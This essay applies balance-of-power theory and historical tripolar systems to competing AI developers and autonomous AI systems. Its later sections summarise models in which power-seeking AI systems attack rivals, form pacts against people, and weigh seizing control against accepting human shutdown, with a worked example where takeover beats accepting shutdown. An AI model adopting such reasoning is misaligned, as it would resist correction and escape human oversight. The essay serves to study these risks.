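A would most like to ally with C, and it could try to outbid B. If A offered C half of B's resources, C would end with 6, the same as in an alliance with B. But A would then have 12, with C as its only rival, and nothing would stop it from taking C's resources later. C can accept only if it has some way to hold A to the bargain. Here again, binding agreements could leave a power worse off, in this case B.

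The example shows the value of each alliance more clearly than its chance of winning. B and C have a combined strength of 9, the same as A, so they can hold A off while they stay together but are not strong enough to defeat it. This may help to explain Wagner's result about inequality. With strengths of 6, 6 and 6, any pair can destroy the third power, while with 9, 6 and 3 the natural alliance produces a standoff.

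Location complicates this in practice. Niou and Ordeshook (1987), in *The geographical imperatives of the balance of power in 3-country systems*, argue that a central country, such as Germany between 1871 and 1945, faces different strategic imperatives from countries at the edge. For AI developers, the closest equivalent to geography is probably dependence on someone else's hardware. A developer that rents its data centre from a rival can't easily join an alliance against that rival, even if the alliance would make sense based on relative power alone.

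The three leading American developers look closer to equal in strength than to a split of 9, 6 and 3. If so, none is the obvious target for the other two, and any two could ally against the third. Among states, by AI computing power alone, the United States outweighed all the others combined in 2025.

### Three ancient systems

Motin then looked for tripolar systems in history and settled on three. To compare them with other systems, Motin counted central wars, which are intense wars that involve most of a system's great powers and may threaten the survival of at least one.

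| System | Powers, strongest first | Central wars | Who started them | One every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean, 281–202 BC | Egypt, the Seleucid Empire, Macedon | 4 | Seleucids 3, Egypt 1 | 20 years |
| China's Three Kingdoms, AD 214–264 | Wei, Wu, Shu (Shu ahead of Wu until 219) | 3 | Shu 1, Wu 1, Wei 1 | 17 years |
| Sixth-century China, 535–577 | Eastern Wei, Liang, Western Wei (the western state second after 548) | 2 | Liang 1, the western state 1 | 22 years |

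The powers in the first system were the kingdoms formed when Alexander the Great's empire broke up. In the last system, dynasties changed and states took new names (Eastern Wei became Northern Qi, Western Wei became Northern Zhou, and Chen replaced Liang), but there were still three states.

Together the tripolar systems lasted 174 years and had nine central wars, or one every 19 years. In an earlier study that drew on Levy's data, Motin found a central war every 39 years in multipolar systems and every 35 years in bipolar ones. Tripolar systems therefore appear to have had them about twice as often as either.

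The power ranked second at the time started seven of the nine wars, the strongest started two, and the weakest started none. Motin did not expect this and offers an explanation after the fact. The strongest power would like to eliminate the others one at a time, but attacking either may unite them against it. The weakest loses if either of the others disappears, because it is left alone with a much stronger power. The second-ranked power has the most to gain from bringing down the strongest, and can usually count on the weakest not to help it resist.

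If every power had been equally likely to start each war, the chance that any one rank would start seven or more of the nine would be only about 2.5 percent. But three of the seven wars were Seleucid attacks on Egypt, largely over the same rich strip of land between Judaea and Syria, so they are hardly independent. Another of the seven began when a rebellious governor in Eastern Wei invited Liang to invade, so Liang only arguably started it.

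Applied to AI, Motin's explanation suggests that a close second would be more dangerous than the leader or a struggling third. Among companies today, the second-placed developer can take the lead by releasing a better model, so it has little reason to attack anyone. It would have more reason if the leader's AI began to speed up the leader's own research so much that nobody could catch up by ordinary means. Even then, unlike the Seleucids, it would face a government that can punish sabotage. AI systems acting for themselves might face no such authority.

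### How reliable is one war every 19 years?

Nine wars is a small sample. If central wars came at random, a true rate anywhere from one every 10 years to one every 42 years could easily have produced nine in 174 years. Both of the rates Motin compares the result with fall within that range. Motin's larger dataset gives one central war every 31 years for bipolar systems and one every 85 for multipolar ones. The multipolar figure makes three look much worse than four or more, but it is an unreliable standard of comparison because it more than doubled when the dataset changed.

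The definition of a central war also biases the result, because such a war has to include most of the great powers. That means two powers in a system of three, but three in a system of five. The First and Fourth Syrian Wars were fought between the Seleucids and Egypt, and Macedon has no recorded part in either. A war between two powers wouldn't have qualified in a system of five.

Separating one war from the next is difficult too. Fighting among the Three Kingdoms hardly ever stopped, and Motin notes that one could treat the whole period as a single conflict. That would bring the total to seven wars, or one every 25 years.

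The choice of cases depends on what counts as a pole. Some scholars call the second half of the Cold War tripolar, but Motin leaves it out because China lacked a nuclear force that could survive a first strike. Schweller treats Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States as the three poles of the Second World War, whereas Motin objects that France was still a leading military power in 1940. Kopalyan uses a broader idea of power, which Motin rejects, and lists eight tripolar systems from the ancient Near East, India, and medieval Europe and the Mediterranean. Scholars also disagree about which countries are poles today. Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, argue that no other country is a rough peer of the United States and China, which would rule out Russia, Motin's third pole.

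A deeper problem is that in all three cases the powers were pieces of a larger empire, and their rulers wanted the whole. The successor kingdoms all hoped to restore Alexander's empire, and both sets of Chinese rulers fought to reunify China. Motin chose the cases because they differ in geography, technology, culture and government, so that any shared pattern would point to polarity as the cause. The rulers' shared ambition is another possible cause, since powers that each want the whole empire may fight often whether there are three of them or six.

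The comparison with multipolar systems also spans different eras, because the 39-year figure comes from the great powers of 1556 to 1945. Nobody can tell from that figure how often five Hellenistic kingdoms would have fought.

So the rate is a weak reason to fear three in particular. The shared ambition may be more informative about AI than the number. Companies competing for customers can all survive on part of the market, but AI systems with open-ended goals, each seeking as many resources as it could get, would be more like the heirs of Alexander.

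### When one power collapses

All three systems ended when one of the powers collapsed, which Wagner's bystander was supposed to prevent. When Wei invaded Shu in 263, Wu tried to help with diversionary attacks, but they failed. Once Shu's fall looked certain, Wu rushed troops in to seize Shu's eastern territory before Wei could. When Northern Zhou overran Northern Qi in 577, Chen tried to take some of Qi's land instead of coming to its rescue.

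Suppose A, B and C start with 9, 6 and 3, and C falls apart from within. If A takes everything C had, A has 12 and B has 6. If B takes it, they have 9 each. B may have had no wish to harm C, and might have rescued it, but now it has to take what C had before A does.

Rivals can also agree to divide a weakened power between them. A large revolt broke out in Egypt in 207 BC, and the death of Ptolemy IV in 204 left the capital, Alexandria, in turmoil. Egypt sought better relations with both Macedon and the Seleucids. Late in 203 the two made a secret pact to divide Egypt's territories and destroy its naval power, and they attacked the following year. By the middle of 200 BC the Seleucid king Antiochus III held the Levant and was threatening the Egyptian heartland, while Philip V of Macedon was taking cities around the Aegean. Egypt and several Greek cities appealed to Rome. Rome intervened against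 both attackers, which ended the Eastern Mediterranean's existence as a separate system of powers.

Motin finds four such scrambles in the three systems. The fourth began in 548, when a revolt weakened Liang and both northern states took land from it. This pattern is probably more reliable than the war rate, because it follows from a simple incentive and doesn't depend on where one war ends and the next begins.

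A frontier developer could also collapse, through bankruptcy, a security disaster or the loss of its staff. Rivals would want its chips, people and models, which differ from provinces. Chips are the most like territory because a chip can serve only one owner at a time, so the leader's rivals would have the same reason as B to keep the leader from getting them. Researchers can split up and go where they like, and they can move quickly. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft offered within days to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. A model's weights can be copied, so two rivals could each have a full set. That gives them less reason to fight over the weights, but it is worse for safety if the model is dangerous and the copies spread.

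If the failing power is a company, a government can manage the competition for its assets. Competition authorities can stop the leading company from buying it, and a court can supervise the sale of its data centres. The government would also have its own reasons to intervene, especially if a foreign buyer wanted the models, and it might keep what it took. If the failing power were a state, or an AI system beyond any government's control, nobody would be in charge of dividing its assets.

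### Why five might be safer

If one of several equal powers collapses and another takes everything it had, the rest can outmatch the winner only if there were at least five powers to begin with. The winner is now twice as strong as each of the others. In a system that began with three powers, the only other one left has half the winner's strength. In a system that began with four, the two others can match the winner if they combine. In a system that began with five, the three others together outweigh it by three to two.

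Morton Kaplan, who turned classical ideas about the balance of power into a formal theory, also wanted at least five major powers. *International Subsystems* names him as the main proponent of the view that multipolar systems are more stable than bipolar ones. A study guide, *Discuss Morton Kaplan's Systems Theory*, lists the conditions. The powers are roughly equal in strength, and their alliances constantly form and dissolve. They seek to grow, by negotiation if possible and by war if necessary. But they stop fighting before they eliminate a major power, let defeated powers back in, accept any of the others as legitimate, and oppose any power that tries to dominate the rest.

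This restraint makes sense when today's enemy may be next year's ally. Three powers have little reason for it. If one is clearly the strongest, the other two have to stay allied against it, so the alliances can't shift.

Europe after 1815 is the usual example of five powers making this work. They settled many of their disputes through congresses and consultation, known as the Concert of Europe. *The New Balance in Asia* describes how the alliance against France soon dissolved because France seemed to accept its defeat. For a time afterwards, no two major powers were at war or closely allied. On this account, the loose alignments probably helped to keep the peace until the rise of Prussia threatened it.

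Five powers failed to keep the peace in 1914, and the Concert hadn't prevented the Crimean War, in which Britain and France fought Russia from 1854 to 1856. The same five had also fought in the Seven Years' War of 1756–63, with Britain and Prussia on one side and Austria, France and Russia on the other. By 1815 there were still five powers, but all five governments had just come through more than twenty years of war and feared revolution at home. That fear also made the Concert dangerous for some of the people living under it. Austrian troops put down a constitutional government in Naples in 1821 with the approval of Prussia and Russia, and French troops did the same in Spain in 1823.

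The case for preferring four or five AI powers to three therefore depends on their being roughly equal, free to change partners, and willing to let a defeated rival survive. Rough equality already looks doubtful among companies, where the fourth and fifth would be followers such as Moonshot. If such a follower has only a small fraction of the leaders' computing power, adding it to an alliance would do little to stop a leader that had just taken over another leader's chips.

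## Who would side with whom?

If two of five roughly equal powers attack a third, the victim and the two bystanders together outweigh the attackers, but the bystanders may not join in. A threatened power can balance (join others against the strongest power), bandwagon (join the strongest power), or buck-pass (leave the resisting to someone else).

Schweller (1994) points out in *Bandwagoning for Profit* that scholars have traditionally expected states to balance against the stronger side, while people who run foreign policy have tended to expect them to bandwagon, or join it. Some states bandwagon out of fear. Others hope to share the winnings, as Italy did in June 1940 when it declared war on France, which was already close to defeat.

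States sometimes side with the strongest power against one they find more threatening. After 1945, western European governments sided with the United States, the stronger superpower, because the Soviet Union was nearer, had huge armies in central Europe and seemed more hostile. AI systems might likewise unite against the one they trusted least, even if another was stronger.

### Waiting for someone else to act

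Buck-passing is tempting because stopping a dangerous power is costly and everyone it threatens benefits, including those who did nothing.

A standard game, the volunteer's dilemma, shows how this depends on the number of powers. Suppose one power is about to become too strong, and any one of the others could stop it alone. Each of them gains if it is stopped, but the one that acts loses half as much as each gains. They can't agree on who should act, so each has to guess whether another will.

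A power that acts is sure to get the benefit but gives up half of it by acting. Waiting is equally attractive only if the chance that all the other bystanders will also wait is 50 percent. With two bystanders, each therefore waits half the time, and the chance that nobody acts is 25 percent (0.5 × 0.5). With three, each waits about 71 percent of the time (the square root of one half), and the chance that nobody acts is about 35 percent. With four, that chance is about 40 percent.

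So in this game, a dangerous power gets its way more often in a system of five than in one of three. The figures probably exaggerate the problem, because real governments can talk to one another. They also don't apply when it takes every bystander to stop the attacker, since a power that knows it is indispensable can't leave the job to others. But they weaken the case for five, because although a larger group can assemble a stronger coalition, each member has more reason to hope that it won't have to join.

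### Dragged into an ally's war

Allies can make the opposite mistake of following each other into war. When two allies are about equally strong, each needs the other to survive, so neither can credibly threaten to stay out of a war the other has started. Scholars call this chain-ganging, after convicts chained together, who all fall if one does. Waltz's example was 1914, when Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war or risk being left alone in the middle of Europe.

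Waltz expected both mistakes in a world of several powers but didn't explain when each would occur. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, proposed that it depends on whether leaders think attacking is easy. If they do, they expect an ally under attack to fall quickly, so they promise help on almost any terms and send it at once. If they think defending is easy, they expect the ally to hold out and the attacker to exhaust itself, so they wait.

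Before 1914, most continental European leaders believed wars could be won quickly. After Russia gave France only lukewarm support in a 1911 crisis over Morocco, French leaders worried more about Russia deserting them than about it drawing them into its quarrels in the Balkans. During a Balkan crisis in 1912, Raymond Poincaré assured the Russian ambassador that France would fight if Russia did. The French defence minister even complained that Russia was responding too weakly to Austria.

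Russia's behaviour counts against a simpler explanation, that states help when they expect to be the next victim and pass the buck when they don't. As late as 1910, Russian generals thought Germany would attack Russia first in a war over the Balkans, yet they resisted a tighter alliance with France. Later they expected Germany to attack France first, and they wanted the tighter alliance because they feared France would collapse without it. In August 1914, Russia invaded East Prussia before it had finished mobilising. Germany moved two army corps east, which may have helped France slightly, and destroyed a Russian army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Britain was safer behind the Channel and at first planned to send only about four divisions.

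In the late 1930s, leaders who remembered the trenches expected another slow war. Stalin thought that France and Britain could resist Germany for a long time without Soviet help, and that the fighting would weaken Germany even if it won. Hitler could therefore attack his victims one at a time. By taking Czechoslovakia, he removed thirty-four divisions from the opposing side and gained the Skoda arms works. France's collapse in 1940 astonished Stalin. Christensen and Snyder think that if he had foreseen it, he would probably have attacked Germany immediately, as Russia had in 1914.

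Leaders were wrong about attack and defence both times, largely because they had drawn their lessons from the previous war.

The theory fits these two cases well, but it was built to explain them. *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) argues that the logic is flawed and that the First World War did not start this way. Allies also hold one another back. Hwang (2025), in *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises*, notes that they frequently try to calm a crisis that involves a partner, and in 1912 Russia believed that Germany was doing this with Austria. France, meanwhile, was urging Russia on, which a country being dragged into war by its ally would be unlikely to do.

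In 1984, Glenn Snyder (not Jack Snyder, Christensen's co-author) described the underlying choice as a dilemma between abandonment and entrapment. A firm promise makes an ally less likely to desert, but also more willing to take risks that endanger its partner. A vague promise makes it easier to stay out of the ally's quarrels, but the ally may look for a better partner.

No two frontier AI actors have ever fought a war, so AI powers would face this dilemma with no earlier case to judge by. If they believed an attack could disable an ally's data centres within hours, they might make their promises to defend each other automatic. A clash between two of them could then draw in all the others before any person had checked how it began. If they instead believed their defences were strong, they might stand by while one of them took over the others one at a time.

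### Do alliances deter attacks?

Brett Ashley Leeds's *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), a statistical study of disputes between states from 1816 to 1944, found that states were less likely to start a militarised dispute with a target whose allies had promised to defend it. They were more likely to start one if other states had promised to join their attack or stay out of it.

*Defense Pacts* (Johnson and Leeds, 2011) extended the analysis to agreements worldwide between 1816 and 2001. Countries with defence pacts were again less likely to be attacked, and they were no more likely to attack others. The second result is reassuring about entrapment, because we would expect allies that felt free to take risks to start more fights.

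Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015) disputed this in *Do Alliances Really Deter*. They divided history into ten-year windows, recorded whether an alliance had formed in the fifth year, and compared how often conflict occurred before and after. Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* (2015) summarises their evidence as showing that alliances do not prevent war.

The two approaches can disagree even when an alliance works. A state might face a 4 percent risk of attack each year until a neighbour starts to arm, which would raise the risk to 12 percent. If the state responds by signing a defence pact that limits the risk to 8 percent, the risk is twice what it was before the neighbour armed but a third lower than it would be without the pact. A before-and-after comparison will therefore make alliances look worse than they are unless it accounts for the growing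 danger.

Comparing allied states with unallied ones can instead overstate how much alliances protect them. Governments may refuse to promise to defend the countries most likely to need help, in which case the allied states would have been safer even without an alliance.

Leeds and Johnson replied in *Theory, data, and deterrence* that their result survived many of their critics' changes. They thought the one change that did matter was unsuitable for testing deterrence.

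*When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* used a formal model to identify cases that could distinguish the two effects, then reanalysed the data from both sides of the debate. The results suggest that alliances provoke conflict only when the two sides have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter it when they do. That would help explain why averages over all alliances are unstable. Williams, in *Alliances and War*, ran a simple test on pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014 and found no significant effect in either direction. Williams suspects the measure was too crude because it counted every defence pact. Johnson and Leeds had left out secret pacts, for example, which can't deter an attacker who doesn't know about them.

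On the whole, the evidence slightly favours public, purely defensive promises. But the condition about history is a worry for AI. The United States and China have decades of experience of each other's alliances and quarrels, while new AI systems acting for themselves would have no such experience of each other. If the pattern holds for them, their first alliances would be the most likely to provoke a fight.

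### Two sides or five?

All of this assumes we know who the possible allies are. That is usually clear among states, but an AI system runs inside a company, and the company operates under a government, so the number of sides depends on which of the three makes the decisions.

Suppose, for illustration, that four American developers, A, B, C and D, have strengths of 6, 5, 4 and 2, and one Chinese developer, E, has a strength of 3. An actor that gets more than half of the total strength of 20 can defeat all the others together.

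If each government commands its own developers, they form two sides, 17 against 3. A can't attack B, and no American developer can ally with E. E has to rely on whatever else its government has, such as nuclear weapons.

If the companies decide for themselves, A is a threat to all the others. Suppose A cripples B and is about to absorb its resources, which would bring A's total to 11. C and D together have 6, which only matches what A has now, so they need E as well.

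| Who decides | Sides | Strengths | E's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two governments | A, B, C and D against E | 17 to 3 | Isolated |
| The companies, and E opposes A | C, D and E against A | 9 to 6 | Needed by C and D |
| The companies, and E joins A | A and E against C and D | 9 to 6 | Needed by A |

E is equally strong in every row, but it goes from having no possible partner to deciding who wins. This happens for much the same reason that the two weaker of three powers tend to ally, except that here the partners come from different countries.

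Control may also change during a crisis. Companies that make their own choices in peacetime may have to obey their governments in a war, so Washington could order C to break a pact with E just when E needed it. If E expects this, it has little reason to make the pact. Beijing has to plan for 17 against 3 however much the American companies quarrel among themselves. Its preparations could give Washington a reason to take command of those companies, which would create the bloc Beijing feared.

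Some plans for AI safety already reflect the division between the United States and China. *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) quotes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for companies in democratic countries to "establish common safety standards". Amodei also wants coordination with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". If only the common standards succeed, the closest ties will be among democratic countries. That may be less stable, since Wayman found less war in the twentieth century when the major powers were less tightly grouped into blocs. Standards shared by American and Chinese developers would be harder to agree on, but they would connect the two sides.

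The AI systems built by A and E could also form a bloc of their own while the two governments were still enemies, which would be less helpful.

### Promises written in code

States often abandon allies because nothing forces them to keep their word. AI systems might be more reliable allies, since a program, unlike a government, can in principle show another program exactly how it will decide.

The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, so both defect and get 1 point each.

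Moshe Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), considered players who submit computer programs to play for them, where each program can read the other before it chooses. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets a payoff of 3. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once and no court enforces the deal. Tennenholtz showed that suitable programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone.

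This program is fragile, since one extra space in the text makes the two programs different, and they defect instead of cooperating. More flexible programs can cooperate whenever each can prove that the other will cooperate too.

Today's AI models don't fit this picture well. Their behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, which researchers can't yet read well enough to prove what a model will do in a new situation. A developer that let a rival inspect the weights would also risk the rival copying them. The rival would still have to check that the same weights were running in every data centre and that nobody would retrain the model afterwards. In the example of the five developers, even a perfectly readable promise by C's system would mean little if C or the American government could overrule the system.

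A more practical approach is to promise something that outsiders can check without understanding the model. Inspectors could count the chips at a site or measure its electricity use. Two developers could also put some of their chips behind a lock that needs both sides' keys. The lock can be simple enough for both to understand, even if neither understands the other's AI. Such methods could verify a promise to limit the size of a training run far more easily than a promise never to attack.

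Reliable promises could largely resolve Glenn Snyder's dilemma. An AI system could commit itself to defend an ally that is attacked first and to stay out if the ally starts the fight. The ally then needn't fear abandonment, but it can't count on support for a war it starts. This works only if the system can tell who attacked first, which is often hard with cyberattacks. A promise to defend the ally no matter who attacked first could be worse than an ordinary alliance, because the system would give up its last means of restraining the ally, the threat to stay out. Benson and co-authors (2013) argue that unconditional pledges embolden states that want to change the existing order.

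The same tools would help aggressors just as much. Two systems that agreed to divide a third's chips would no longer abandon the pact for fear of betrayal, and they could make a similar pact against people. Leeds's finding about promises to stay out suggests that even a pact with no promise to fight can be dangerous. In August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union agreed not to attack each other and secretly divided eastern Europe between them. Better tools for keeping promises would have strengthened that pact too, and Germany invaded Poland nine days after it was signed.

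### Does a shared danger unite rivals?

If advanced AI threatened everyone, rival powers would have a strong reason to work together. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why they so often don't. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes his idea of "survival interdependence", in which each state's survival increasingly depends on what other states do, whether or not states recognise it. Sears argued that treating threats to everyone as matters of national security can make them worse.

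In his dissertation, which *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* summarises, Sears compared the 1940s attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014. His main conclusion was that action depends on whether the great powers reach a consensus, which is less likely when they fear one another more than the common threat. He traced this to how stable the distribution of power is, which groups have influence at home, and what leaders believe about the danger.

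The two older cases turned out differently. In 1946, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international system of control was working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban first. Neither trusted the other enough to go first, and both built large arsenals. In 1969, the United States renounced biological weapons on its own, partly because it doubted their military value, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed three years later. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its own programme.

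AI looks more like the atomic bomb in this respect. Governments expect great military and economic benefits from it, and the balance of power in AI is changing quickly. Governments may also find it harder to reverse course later. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses the bomb as a warning of how a technology that endangers everyone can become locked in once states adopt it.

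Gunitsky gives an example of one government expressing both fears. In September 2026, China's state security minister wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, while the country's internet regulator warned about advanced models escaping from isolated test environments. The minister's warning is a reason for China to build stronger AI, and the regulator's is a reason to cooperate with the Americans.

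Governments would find it easier to choose cooperation if they agreed on how large the shared danger was. Gunitsky notes that prominent figures in AI put the chance of catastrophe between 10 and 25 percent, but says these are personal judgments, because there are no past cases from which to calculate the odds. A government that believes the risk is 20 percent might give up a great deal to reduce it, while one that believes it is 0.1 percent might see a request to do so as a trick to slow its AI development.

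Bitter rivals have joined forces against a common enemy, but sometimes very late. The Soviet Union allied itself with Britain only after Germany invaded it in June 1941. By then Stalin knew whom to fear, and the Soviet Union was large enough to survive the initial attack. Governments that waited for equally clear proof of a threat from AI might have no time to form an alliance.

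## Would several systems stay several, or would one win out?

The rivals of a rising power can unite against it or build their own defences only if they have enough time. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have modelled how much time rivals would need if the powers were AI systems acting for themselves and seeking power. They ask whether the first such system would end up as the only one. They hope it wouldn't, because they think people would be safer with several, but the model doesn't depend on that preference.

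### A race between attack and defence

The simplest version has two systems. The first attacks the second as soon as it can, and the second builds a defence as soon as it can. An attack permanently disables a system that has no defence, while a finished defence stops every attack. Three lengths of time decide the result: the lag between the two systems, the time the first needs to plan and carry out an attack, and the time the second needs to plan and carry out a defence. The first system ends up alone if

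attack time < lag + defence time.

This condition favours the attacker. A rival that can defend itself exactly as fast as the leader can attack still loses, because it starts later.

Takeoff is the period between a system coming into existence and being both free to pursue its own goals and able to attack or defend. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that takeoff is equally long for both systems, so it delays the attack and the defence by the same amount and its length doesn't affect the result. Say the second system comes into existence 15 days after the first, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3. If takeoff lasts 100 days, the first system can attack on day 130, but the second has its defence ready on day 118 (15 + 100 + 3), 12 days earlier. If takeoff lasts 10 days, the attack comes on day 40 and the defence is ready on day 28, again 12 days earlier.

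Nick Bostrom argued that the shape of takeoff also matters. In his example, two projects start six months apart. Each takes nine months to get from human-level AI to a crossover point, after which progress is much faster, and three more months to reach superintelligence. The leader is then superintelligent three months before the follower reaches the crossover. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the shape of takeoff makes no difference, because a finished defence holds however strong the attacker is. They accept that it would matter if the outcome of an attack depended on the two sides' relative strength. The outcome probably does depend on this, since a defence designed by a roughly human-level system may well not stop a superintelligence.

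Nobody knows how long these things would take, so they also model each time with a normal distribution. The table gives two of their examples, with each mean followed by its standard deviation. The unit is assumed to be days.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that the first system ends up alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | almost 100% |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | about 0.3% |

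In the second row, the attack comes 12 days too late on average. The combined standard deviation is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days, so the leader would need to beat the average by nearly three standard deviations. But these spreads are very narrow for quantities that nobody has measured. If the standard deviations for lag and attack time were 10 days instead of 3, the leader's chance would be about 20 percent.

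Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use cybersecurity as a guide to whether attack or defence would be quicker. Attackers there seem to have the edge when both sides invest little, and defenders may gain it when both invest a lot. For example, a defender's software might have ten flaws, all equally hard to find. If attacker and defender each find one at random, the chance that the defender has fixed the one the attacker found is only 10 percent. If each finds five, the chance that the defender has fixed all five that the attacker found is about 0.4 percent. If each finds all ten, no attack works. Defence could therefore look hopeless for a long time before it became complete. In practice, people looking for flaws tend to find the same easy ones first, which helps the defender.

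### When an attack is worth the risk

In the next version of the model, the leader no longer attacks automatically. It attacks only if it expects to do better that way than by leaving its rival alone:

p × V + (1 − p) × F > N.

Here p is the chance of success, V the value of winning, F the value of attacking and failing, and N the value of not attacking. The leader therefore attacks when p is greater than (N − F)/(V − F).

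Suppose V is 100 and N is 60. If a failed attack only wastes some resources and leaves the leader with 50, it will attack whenever its chance of success is above 20 percent. If failure leaves it with 0, it needs a chance above 60 percent, and if retaliation brings it down to −100, it needs a chance above 80 percent. If failure would leave it no worse off than peace, any chance of success is enough.

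Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it may be easier to change these values, and what the systems believe, than to change the attack, defence and lag times. Retaliation or a loss of trade would lower F. Developers could lower V by building systems whose goals have a ceiling, so that ruling alone adds little. With V at 70 and F at 0, the leader would need about an 86 percent chance of success. The second system almost always does best to defend, because it loses much less by defending than by being disabled.

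The second system could also attack, but it would win that way only if its lag and attack time together were shorter than the leader's defence time. If the second system were 15 days behind and needed 30 days to attack, the leader would have to take more than 45 days to build a defence, and the second system would be undefended in the meantime.

Uncertainty about who is ahead further discourages attacks. In the first row of the table, the leader is almost certain to win. A system that has the same attack and defence times but thinks it is equally likely to be first or second has only about a 50 percent chance of winning, because from second place its attack would arrive after 66 days and the defence takes 3. It also has more reason to work on its own defence.

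That is nearly the opposite of Waltz's view of states, in which misjudging a rival's strength causes wars. Better information usually helps two sides find a deal, but in this model no deals are possible. If the model is right, openness has a drawback. In November 2026, OpenAI released internal measurements of its models' progress to support shared safety standards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". AI systems that could work out from such figures who was ahead would have one less reason to hold back.

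### Beating every rival at once

With more than two systems, the leader ends up alone only if it defeats all the others. If it has an independent 90 percent chance of defeating each rival, its chance of defeating them all is 81 percent with two rivals, 73 percent with three and 66 percent with four. A leader that attacks only if its chance of success is above 80 percent would therefore attack two rivals but not three, while one that needs only 60 percent would attack even four.

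The 90 percent should itself fall as rivals are added, because an attacker has to divide its resources among them. If the leader needs 6 days to attack one rival with everything it has, it might need 24 days to attack four at once. When each rival has a lag of 15 days and a defence time of 3 days, the single attack succeeds with 12 days to spare, but all four simultaneous attacks fail.

Even if no single system wins out, the number of systems can still shrink. Suppose the leader attacks four rivals and has an independent 90 percent chance of eliminating each. At least one rival survives in 34 percent of such attacks, but in 29 percent exactly one does, which reduces five systems to two. All four rivals survive only once in 10,000 attacks.

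### Shared flaws, human intervention and mergers

The 66 percent chance against four rivals also assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently. Rivals that use the same chips or software may share a flaw. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the leader has found a flaw that defeats everyone, and that otherwise it has an even chance against each rival. Its chance against any single rival is still 90 percent, but its chance against all four rises from 66 to 81 percent. Making the systems more varied would help, though Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that they might then be harder to align by the same method.

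The model leaves out the possibility that people might shut the leader down before it attacks anyone. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) studies a related choice, in which a single system either accepts the risk of shutdown or seizes control. In one example, the system earns one unit of reward per step, faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown at each step, and values each step 1 percent less than the one before. Accepting human control is then worth about 50 units to it. Seizing control is worth 99 units minus whatever the system loses in the takeover, so it prefers to seize control unless it would lose more than about 49 units.

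People who can do the same calculation have a reason to shut the system down first. Saklakov concludes that peace is stable only if the system would lose by fighting. He assumes that a takeover always succeeds, and he leaves the case of several systems open. Still, the analysis suggests that people could remove the leading system before it attacked its rivals, but that a leading system that expected this might attack sooner.

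The systems might also prefer a deal to a fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt it, because each side has reasons to misrepresent its strength and the leader could accept a concession and attack anyway. A deal might be more likely if the leader needed something that only its rival could keep producing, or if the systems could make enforceable promises of the kind discussed earlier. But a deal can also end in a merger, in which two systems pool their aims and resources. That avoids a war between them but leaves one fewer pole, so the original set of separate systems does not last.

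The assumption that helps the rivals most is that a defence, once finished, works forever. If a defence has to keep up with an improving attacker, surviving the first attack isn't enough, and the size of the lead matters for as long as both systems exist.

### Are leads growing?

AI that speeds up AI research is the main reason to expect a leader to pull away. Davidson (2026) divides the process into three stages in *Updates from METR report*. A better model supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces a better model. Computing power could become a bottleneck at the second stage, because researchers need it for experiments however much labour they have.

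Such a loop widens the difference in strength between two developers on any given day, but it doesn't by itself lengthen the lag between them. If they follow the same path of improvement 15 days apart, the follower reaches every point on it 15 days later, however steep the path becomes.

The same lag also becomes more dangerous if AI gets faster at attacking. If the attack and defence times in the second row of the table are divided by ten, to 3 days and 0.3 days, while the lag stays at 15 days, the leader goes from almost never winning to almost always winning. To remain safe, followers would have to shorten their lag as attacks sped up.

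There is good evidence that progress has sped up at two of the leading developers. One measure is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning, which trains the model to carry out tasks. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for the evaluation group METR, which cover 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

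METR staff spent eleven weeks at the other developer, Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that the capability scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

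Davidson notes that growth in Anthropic's training compute did not speed up in the same period. This counts against the view that extra research labour barely helps without faster growth in compute. But compute may still limit progress to several times today's pace. If so, a developer with more chips may eventually overtake one with better models.

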